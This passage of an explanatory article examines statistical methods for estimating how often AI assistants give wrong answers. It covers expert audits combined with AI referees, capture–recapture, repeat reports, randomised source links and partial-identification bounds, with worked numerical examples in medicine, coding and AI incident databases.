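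Human audits can miss errors in a similar way. In the news audit, the broadcasters' project teams rechecked every issue that a journalist had marked as significant to see whether the evidence supported it. This should have removed many false alarms, but it was not designed to find significant errors the journalists had overlooked.

### Many AI labels and a few expert ones

AI referees cost less than experts but are biased. "Prediction-Powered Inference" (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name that combines the two. An AI referee labels a large random sample, and both the AI and experts label a small one. The auditor measures the difference between the AI's rate and the experts' rate on the small sample, then adjusts the AI's rate on the large sample by that difference.

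Suppose an AI referee labels 100,000 medical conversations and marks 8.5% as wrong. Doctors and the AI both label a further 1,000 drawn at random. The doctors find errors in 10.4% of these and the AI in 8.9%, so the AI's rate is 1.5 percentage points too low. Adding this difference to the original 8.5% gives an estimated error rate of 10%.

The auditor doesn't need to know the AI's sensitivity or specificity, because the AI makes each kind of mistake equally often, on average, in the large and small samples. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore get valid confidence intervals without assuming anything about how good the AI is.

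But a poor AI can make the estimate less precise than the doctors' labels would be on their own. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a number, λ, that sets how much the AI's labels count:

estimate = experts' rate + λ × (AI's rate in the large sample − AI's rate in the small sample)

With λ = 1, the estimate is 10.4% + (8.5% − 8.9%) = 10%, the same as before. With λ = 0, the auditor ignores the AI and uses the doctors' 10.4%. The AI marked a higher share of conversations as wrong in the small sample than in the large one, so the small sample probably contained slightly more errors than usual by chance, and the formula lowers the doctors' rate to allow for this. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the AI is biased, and that a good choice of λ makes it at least as precise as the experts' labels alone.

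The table gives the margin of error for a true rate of 10%, with 1,000 expert labels, 100,000 AI labels and an AI specificity of 0.95. The last column uses the λ that makes the margin smallest:

| AI's sensitivity | Experts alone | λ = 1 | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | ± 1.9 points | ± 1.6 points | ± 1.4 points |
| 0.4 | ± 1.9 points | ± 2.0 points | ± 1.7 points |

With the better AI, the 1,000 expert labels are about as informative as 1,850 would be without it, compared with only about 1,150 for the weaker AI. AI referees therefore save the fewest expert labels in the domains where they struggle, which are probably also where users most need an audit.

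The method also assumes the experts' labels are correct. If the doctors miss a third of the medical errors and raise no false alarms, the estimate will settle at about 6.7%, no matter how many conversations the AI labels. The doctors' sample must also come from medical conversations, because the AI's mistakes about code don't show what mistakes it makes about drugs.

### Privacy, cost and disputed answers

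Only the company that runs an assistant can draw a random sample of all its conversations, and many of those conversations are private. The warfarin patient, for example, didn't agree to let a stranger read about his health. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT had AI models rather than people read the conversations, but an audit without human readers has no expert labels to correct the models' mistakes.

Researchers outside the AI companies depend on users who agree to share their chats. WildChat's users did so in return for free access. They may have asked different questions from paying customers, and some presumably kept their most personal problems to themselves.

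Expert review is also slow. Potts and Sudhof found that thoroughly reviewing a single chat can take a person extensive research and is often feasible only with AI assistance. If a doctor needs 20 minutes per conversation and charges £90 an hour, 1,000 conversations cost £30,000. An audit of five domains, with two groups of users in each of two years, needs 20 such samples and costs £600,000 at the same rate. A large AI company can afford this, but a university department or charity probably can't.

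Some questions don't have an agreed answer. Journalists in the news audit found a significant issue other than sourcing in 40% of the answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", and a different panel might have given a very different figure. Two employment lawyers could disagree about whether a dismissed employee should accept a £10,000 settlement. Scientists have different priorities too. Martin-Boyle and colleagues noticed that their experts concentrated on different types of error. A single error rate for such answers would mostly reflect who judged them, but an auditor can give them to several referees and publish how often the referees disagree.

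The referee may also lack information that the user had. If a patient asks about ibuprofen without mentioning that he takes warfarin, the answer may look reasonable in the transcript even though it missed what he needed. Even a medical expert couldn't tell that from the chat.

### Failures too rare to sample

A random sample works well for errors that occur in 5% or 10% of conversations but badly for errors in one in 100,000. If a failure occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance that a sample of n contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once p is larger than about 3/n. An auditor who checks 1,000 conversations and finds no failures can therefore say, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 0.3%. In a service with a million conversations, there could still be up to about 3,000 failures.

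To show that a failure is rarer than one in a million, the auditor would have to check about three million conversations without finding a single case. At 20 minutes each, that would take a million hours, or more than 500 years for one full-time doctor.

An AI screen can direct experts to the most suspicious conversations, but it can miss dangerous answers, and a random sample of the rest may be too small to show how many. Suppose a company has 10 million conversations and its screen flags 10,000 as possibly dangerous. Experts check all of these and confirm 40 dangerous answers. They also check a random 3,000 of the remaining 9.99 million and find none. The rate among the remainder could be as high as 0.1%, so the total number of dangerous answers could be from 40 to about 10,000.

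A report can reveal a failure this rare, which an affordable audit would almost certainly miss. If one patient's family shows that an assistant told him to take a lethal dose, the company knows that the failure is possible, even if its last 3,000 random checks found nothing wrong.

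## Correcting the counts without checking the answers

When an audit is too expensive or the conversations are private, statisticians can still estimate how many errors a count misses. Their methods rely on assumptions about how people notice or report errors instead of checks of the answers, and the estimates can be badly wrong if those assumptions are false.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied any of these methods to users' reports of AI errors. A few studies have tried them on related problems or proposed them for AI incidents. The worked AI examples below therefore use invented numbers.

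### Two sources and their overlap

A count from one source can't separate the error rate from the detection rate. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (Gadrich and Katriel, 2017) shows that both can be estimated from the counts of two independent inspectors.

The usual method is capture–recapture, which began as a way to count animals. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2013) traces it to Petersen, who estimated the number of fish migrating into the Limfjord in 1896, and to Lincoln, who counted waterfowl in 1930.

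Suppose an assistant has made T errors. Users find n1 of them, a separate team of testers finds n2, and m errors are on both lists. If every error is equally easy to find and the two groups work independently, the users should find the same share of the testers' errors as of all errors:

m / n2 = n1 / T, so T = n1 × n2 / m

With 1,000 errors and a detection rate of 0.325 in both groups, each group finds 325 errors, and about 106 are on both lists. The formula then correctly gives a total of about 1,000 errors.

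It fails if some errors are easier to find than others. Suppose that half of the 1,000 errors have d = 0.6 in both groups and half have d = 0.05:

| | Easy errors | Hard errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Found by users | 300 | 25 | 325 |
| Found by testers | 300 | 25 | 325 |
| Found by both | 180 | 1.25 | 181 |
| Estimate from the formula | 500 | 500 | 583 |

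The two groups together found 469 different errors. An analyst who trusted the estimated total of 583 would think the groups had missed 114, when they had actually missed 531.

Nearly all of the overlap consists of easy errors. Users found 56% of the testers' errors but only 32.5% of all errors. The 56% equals the mean detection rate among reported errors in the original version of this example, so capture–recapture has the same bias as the reports themselves. If each error is equally easy for both groups, the estimate is T × E[d]² / E[d²], where T is the true number of errors and d is the probability of detecting a given error. This estimate is too low whenever d varies between errors.

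Errors that neither group can detect don't affect the estimate. If the assistant had made another 10,000 errors that no user or tester could recognise, both groups would still find 325 and the estimate would still be 583.

An analyst who can sort the errors by difficulty can apply the formula to each half separately. With the average numbers in the table, both estimates are correct. But nobody can find 1.25 errors, and the estimate for the hard half depends on whether the overlap happens to be none, one, two or three:

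| Hard errors on both lists | Chance of this overlap | Basic estimate | Chapman's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | None | 675 |
| 1 | 37% | 625 | 337 |
| 2 | 24% | 313 | 224 |
| 3 | 9% | 208 | 168 |

The true number is 500. The last column uses a common adjustment by Douglas Chapman, (n1 + 1) × (n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1, which avoids division by zero and so always gives an estimate, though the estimate is unreliable in this case.

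Webster and Kemp worked out the exact average number of missed items, assuming that every possible total is equally likely beforehand. The average is finite only if the overlap is more than two, and the standard deviation only if it is more than three. For the hard errors, the overlap is two or fewer 88% of the time, so the data usually can't rule out enormous totals. An analyst can get a finite average by assuming that very large totals are unlikely, but the result then depends heavily on that assumption.

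Sorting by domain instead of difficulty would help only if errors within each domain were about equally noticeable, which isn't true even of coding.

### Finding two independent sources

Even if all errors were equally easy to find, the estimate would still require the two sources to be independent. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) points out that analysts generally can't verify independence from the data, because the data don't include the cases that neither source found.

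If items found by one source are also more likely to appear in the other, the estimate is too low. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) describes a 1998 study that compared six search engines to estimate the size of the web. Because the engines tended to index the same pages, the researchers treated their estimate as a lower bound.

Public AI incident databases have this problem. Mengesha and colleagues say that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor probably draw on many of the same news sources. If one database had 1,000 incidents and the other 2,000, with 800 in common, the formula would give a total of 2,500, but this would be closer to the number of incidents the news covers than to the number that happen. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares AI incidents with companies' risk disclosures, adds that databases built on media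 coverage over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies and organisations.

When the two sources are good at finding different errors, the estimate is too high instead of too low. If users notice 60% of one half of the errors and 5% of the other, while testers do the reverse, each group again finds 325. The overlap falls to 30, and the estimate rises to about 3,500 for the same 1,000 errors. Court filings are an extreme case. Opponents see only the invented citations that the lawyers missed, so the two lists hardly overlap and the estimate could be almost any size.

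A company could use an AI judge as its second source, but the judge's false alarms would distort the result. In the example with equal detection rates, suppose the judge also flags 100 correct answers to which no user objects. Its flags increase from 325 to 425, the overlap stays at 106, and the estimate rises from 1,000 to about 1,300.

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) shows how hard such false alarms are to identify. Five AI judges looked for hallucinations in the answers of two models that coached people on dental hygiene. On the same 200 answers from one of these models, one judge flagged 3.5% and another 21.5%. Across both models, the stricter judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, flagged 39 answers that none of the other four did. No expert had checked the answers, so the researchers couldn't tell whether these were real errors or false alarms.

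Several judges can also raise the same false alarm. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that check citations, the majority verdict of three AI models was right for 97.5% of 80 invented citations, but for only 33% of 52 real papers that an earlier round of labelling had wrongly marked as invented. If two of these models were the sources, some of the overlap would be false alarms that both had raised.

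A source that finds nothing, like the monitor in *Catching One in Five*, is useless. However, in 125 of 220 conversations, the AI judge behind that monitor wrote notes about a suspected bug, which the monitor's final verdict didn't use. These notes would make a better source for capture–recapture than the verdicts, although someone would still have to remove the false alarms.

The closest recent attempt to apply capture–recapture to AI-assisted work has a similar weakness. In *Context Engineering* (2026), one reviewer found no defects, another found 12, and Chapman's formula estimated a total of 12. When one reviewer finds nothing, the formula always returns the other's count, so this estimate is no evidence that the review was complete.

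Gadrich and Katriel also studied what to do when nobody can match the two lists. A company might know how many complaints and how many support emails it received each day, without knowing which ones concerned the same error. Both counts should rise on days with more errors, so the covariance between them (how strongly they vary together) contains information about the total:

average errors per day = (average count 1 × average count 2) / covariance

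Gadrich and Katriel's formula assumes that errors follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. This assumption may suit defects on a factory item, but chat traffic also varies with weekends, holidays and new releases. If an assistant makes 1,000 errors a day on average with a standard deviation of 100, the variance is 10,000 instead of 1,000, and the formula gives 100 errors a day. Gadrich and Katriel also show that the estimate becomes less precise as either detection rate approaches zero, which is when an analyst most needs it.

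Drawing one of two sources at random is a reliable way to make them independent. Ge and colleagues do this with a cancer registry. They divide the number of cases found only in the random sample by the share of patients sampled, then add the confirmed cases from existing reports. The clinic in the previous section did the same calculation, but its doctors had to read the sampled conversations, so this method still requires an audit.

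### Repeat reports of the same defect

Cities that rely on residents to report potholes and fallen trees have a similar problem. If one neighbourhood reports fewer of them, it may have fewer, or its residents may be less likely to report them. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) uses repeat reports of the same incident to separate the two explanations. It proves that this can't be done from the reports alone if the duplicates are discarded.

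The first report shows that the incident exists. From that moment, the researchers count further reports until the city inspects the site or a fixed period ends. If reports arrive independently at a constant average rate (a Poisson process), then

reporting rate = repeat reports / time observed

Suppose residents report 200 fallen branches, the city inspects each one ten days after the first report, and 400 repeat reports arrive in the meantime. That is 400 reports in 2,000 branch-days, or 0.2 per branch per day. At that rate, a new branch would get its first report after five days on average, and a branch that lay there for only ten days would have a 14% chance of going unreported (exp(−0.2 × 10)).

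Liu and colleagues applied a more elaborate version of this method to more than 100,000 reports to New York City's parks department. For hazardous trees in poor condition, they estimated an average wait of 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For tree roots that had damaged sewers or pavements, the estimates were 111 and 221 days. City inspectors explained that most residents have trouble spotting root problems because the damage is often underground. The reporting rate in this method therefore combines d and r.

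The method could work for AI when many users encounter the same defect. Suppose an update makes an assistant give everyone the wrong maximum dose of a common painkiller. After the first report, another 20,000 people receive the same answer before the company fixes it, and 40 of them report it. The company can estimate d × r for this kind of error at 40 / 20,000, or 0.2%. A similar defect that reached 500 people would have a 37% chance of producing no reports (0.998⁵⁰⁰).

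One-off answers produce no repeat reports to count. If the assistant tells a dismissed employee to accept a £10,000 settlement, nobody else receives that advice about that case. Liu and colleagues warn that their method suits public incidents that different people come across, such as potholes, and doesn't easily handle private ones, such as bed bugs in a flat, though they suggest software bugs as another use. AI errors fall between public and private incidents, because an assistant may make the same mistake in different words each time, and someone has to recognise the answers as duplicates.

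The reports must also be independent. If the first user posts a screenshot that goes viral, hundreds of people may ask the AI the same question and complain. An estimate of d × r based on those complaints will be far too high for a defect that gets no publicity.

Variation between incidents also biases the estimated reporting rate, because an incident enters the data only after someone reports it. Incidents that are hard to notice are under-represented, and a defect that no user can notice is never included. The estimated rate is therefore too high for the incidents that are missing. In New York, the main model had to allow for about two-thirds of incidents getting no repeat reports for reasons that the Poisson process didn't explain.

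Software testers use repeat reports to estimate how likely the next user is to meet a defect that nobody has reported yet. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, divide the number of defects reported exactly once by the total number of reports. If 13 of 325 reports concern defects that nobody else reported, the estimate is 4%. They call it an upper bound because it is too high on average, but it can be too low in a given case. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate was at least as high as the true probability in only 53% of runs.

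More importantly, the calculation needs a record, such as automatic crash data, of every defect users *encounter*. If it used complaints about an assistant instead, the 4% would apply to the next complaint, not the next user. It would not account for the warfarin patient, who encountered a defect without noticing it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) uses related statistics to estimate how often a machine-learning system will face situations its data barely covered, but an unfamiliar situation is not the same as an unnoticed error.

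### Giving some users help with checking

A company can learn about d by making answers easier to check for some of its users. It generates an answer as usual, then shows links to reliable sources in a random half of conversations. If e and r are the same in both halves,

reports with help / reports without help = (e × d_help × r) / (e × d × r) = d_help / d

where d_help is the detection rate with the links. Nobody can notice more than 100% of errors, so d_help is at most 1, and d is at most 1 divided by the ratio. If users with links report three times as many errors, unaided users notice at most a third.

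The company doesn't need to know the error rate or the reporting rate, and it doesn't need to read the conversations in which nobody complained. But the limit can be far above the true value. The table shows what the company would find if unaided users noticed 5% of medical errors:

| Detection rate with help | Ratio of reports | Limit on the unaided rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 100% |
| 15% | 3 | 33% |
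| 40% | 8 | 12.5% |
| 80% | 16 | 6.3% |

The top row could mean either that users already notice every error or that they ignored the links, so a large ratio is informative but a ratio close to 1 is not.

The limit also has a margin of error. With 90 reports from one half and 30 from the other, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 2 to 4.5, so the unaided rate could be as high as 50%.

The most serious threat is a change in r, the chance that a user reports an error she has noticed. A user with a source in front of her can prove that the assistant was wrong, which may make her more willing to complain. Suppose that unaided users notice 50% of errors, the links raise this to 75%, and users with links are also twice as likely to report what they notice. Reports then triple, and the company wrongly concludes that unaided users notice at most a third of errors.

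Mistaken complaints can do the same. If the links just make people suspicious, they will complain about more correct answers. Suppose the error rate is 10% and users notice 80% of errors with or without the links, but the links raise the share of correct answers they complain about from 1% to 10%. Complaints then rise from 8.9% of conversations to 17%. The ratio of 1.9 would put the limit at 52%, well below the true 80%. The company can avoid this by having experts check the complaints and counting only those about real errors, which is much less work than an audit.

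If the assistant uses the sources to improve its answers, e falls in the group with help and the ratio shrinks, so the limit becomes looser but remains true. A higher error rate in that group would invalidate the limit. People who know they will get links might ask harder questions, which could raise e, so the company should randomise by conversation and add the links only after the assistant has generated the answer.

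In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, people randomly assigned to see search results were better at recognising false answers, but participants only rated answers and had no opportunity to report them. Those who saw search results also formed a lower opinion of the AI overall. In a real service, such users might be more willing to complain about anything, which would make the limit too low.

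Researchers can sometimes compare periods when nobody can run an experiment. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates the number of invented citations in four large collections of papers without deciding which individual citations are invented. It first measures how many citations matched no known work before language models existed, which were ordinary mistakes and failures of the matching software. It attributes the increase since then to AI.

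If 2% of citations had no match before AI and 2.5% have none now, the estimated share invented by AI is 0.5%. But if ordinary mistakes would otherwise have fallen to 1.8%, the true share is 0.7%. The estimate covers only invented citations that researchers missed in their own checks, so it reflects e × (1 − d) rather than e. Private chats with AI also have no pre-AI period to use as a baseline.

### A range for the error rate

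If analysts knew d, they could divide the reported count by it. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) makes this kind of correction for an automatic hallucination detector, multiplying the detector's count by its precision (the share of its flags that are right) and dividing by its recall (the share of hallucinations it finds, the equivalent of d). The researchers could estimate both from labelled examples, but nobody has a dependable figure for the recall of ordinary users.

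The economist Charles Manski developed an approach for situations like this, called partial identification. Analysts state a range they are willing to defend for an unknown quantity, rather than a single value, and work out every answer consistent with that range and the data.

In the earlier example, a million medical conversations produced 100 reports. If all of them were genuine and r was 2%, users noticed 5,000 errors, so e × d = 0.5%. Without any assumption about d, the error rate could be anywhere from 0.5%, if users notice every error, to 100%. If d is between 2% and 20%, then e is between 0.5% / 20% = 2.5% and 0.5% / 2% = 25%, which includes the true rate of 10%. If r could also be anything from 1% to 4%, the range widens to 1.25%–50%.

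The same calculation for coding, with 600 reports from a million conversations and r at 2%, gives e × d = 3%. If users notice between 40% and 80% of coding errors, the error rate in coding is between 3.75% and 7.5%. Whether an analyst can rank the two domains then depends on the range for medicine:

| Stated range for d in medicine | Implied error rate in medicine | Domain with more errors |
|---|---|---|
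| 2% to 20% | 2.5% to 25% | Unknown |
| 3% to 6% | 8.3% to 16.7% | Medicine |
| 25% to 50% | 1% to 2% | Coding |

Coding has six times as many reports as medicine, so medicine has more errors if a coding error is more than six times as likely as a medical error to be noticed and reported. An analyst who can defend a ratio of at least eight can conclude that medicine has more errors without knowing r or setting separate ranges for d. But if the ratio might be anywhere from three to 20, the analyst can't tell from the reports which domain has more errors.

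Trends can be corrected in the same way. In the earlier example, reports about an assistant fell by 60% in a year. The error rate fell too, unless users' detection rate dropped by 60% or more. If the detection rate in the second year was between 50% and 100% of its previous level, the error rate must have fallen by between 20% and 60%.

The stated range for d needs evidence. The lay readers who rejected only 13% of inaccurate medical answers suggest a low d, but they were judging answers from a very old model in an experiment. A trial with links could supply an upper limit. If it showed that patients notice at most a third of medical errors, e would have to be at least 0.5% / 0.33 = 1.5%. A lower limit on d is much harder to find, because a lack of complaints doesn't prove that users would have noticed an error. Without a lower limit, reports can't rule out a very high error rate.

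### Bounds for AI incident data

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) proposes using partial identification on public incident data to study whether an AI failure is more likely to cause harm when the system acts with less human oversight. The paper's example is Knight Capital, a trading firm whose automated software lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012.

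They recognise that the AI Incident Database over-represents highly visible events, and suggest using Manski's bounds to show how much of an apparent link between automation and harm this bias could explain. The true link would lie in an interval that widens with the share of incidents that go unreported. They don't derive the interval, and they leave calculating it from data to others.

The idea is sound, but knowing the share of incidents that went unreported isn't enough to produce a useful interval. Suppose failures were equally common in both groups, but a database holds 300 incidents with highly automated systems and 100 with closely supervised ones, an apparent ratio of 3. An analyst who knew only that 90% of all incidents went unreported could work out that 3,600 are missing, but not which group they belong to. The true ratio could be anywhere from 300 / 3,700, or 0.08, if they all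 belong to the supervised group, to 3,900 / 100, or 39, if they all belong to the automated group.

The conclusion depends on how much the *reported* share could differ between the groups. If automated incidents were between half and twice as likely to be reported as supervised ones, the true ratio is between 1.5 and 6, and automation still looks more harmful. If the shares could differ by a factor of four in either direction, the range is 0.75 to 12 and the conclusion no longer holds. A factor of four is quite conceivable, because automated failures may well be more newsworthy, as Knight Capital's was.

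Srivastava and Sah also recommend the E-value, which measures how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to explain a result. For a ratio of 3, the E-value is 3 + √(3 × 2), or about 5.4. That figure could give false reassurance about missing reports, because a reporting rate only three times as high for automated systems would produce the whole effect.

Even with better bounds, the database would cover only harms and near harms. To estimate how often a failure leads to harm, an analyst also needs to know about failures that someone stopped in time. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge this and point to aviation, where crews report near misses in confidence. They think the most direct way to get the missing figures is to partner with the companies that run AI systems, since those companies may have logs of failures that never became news.
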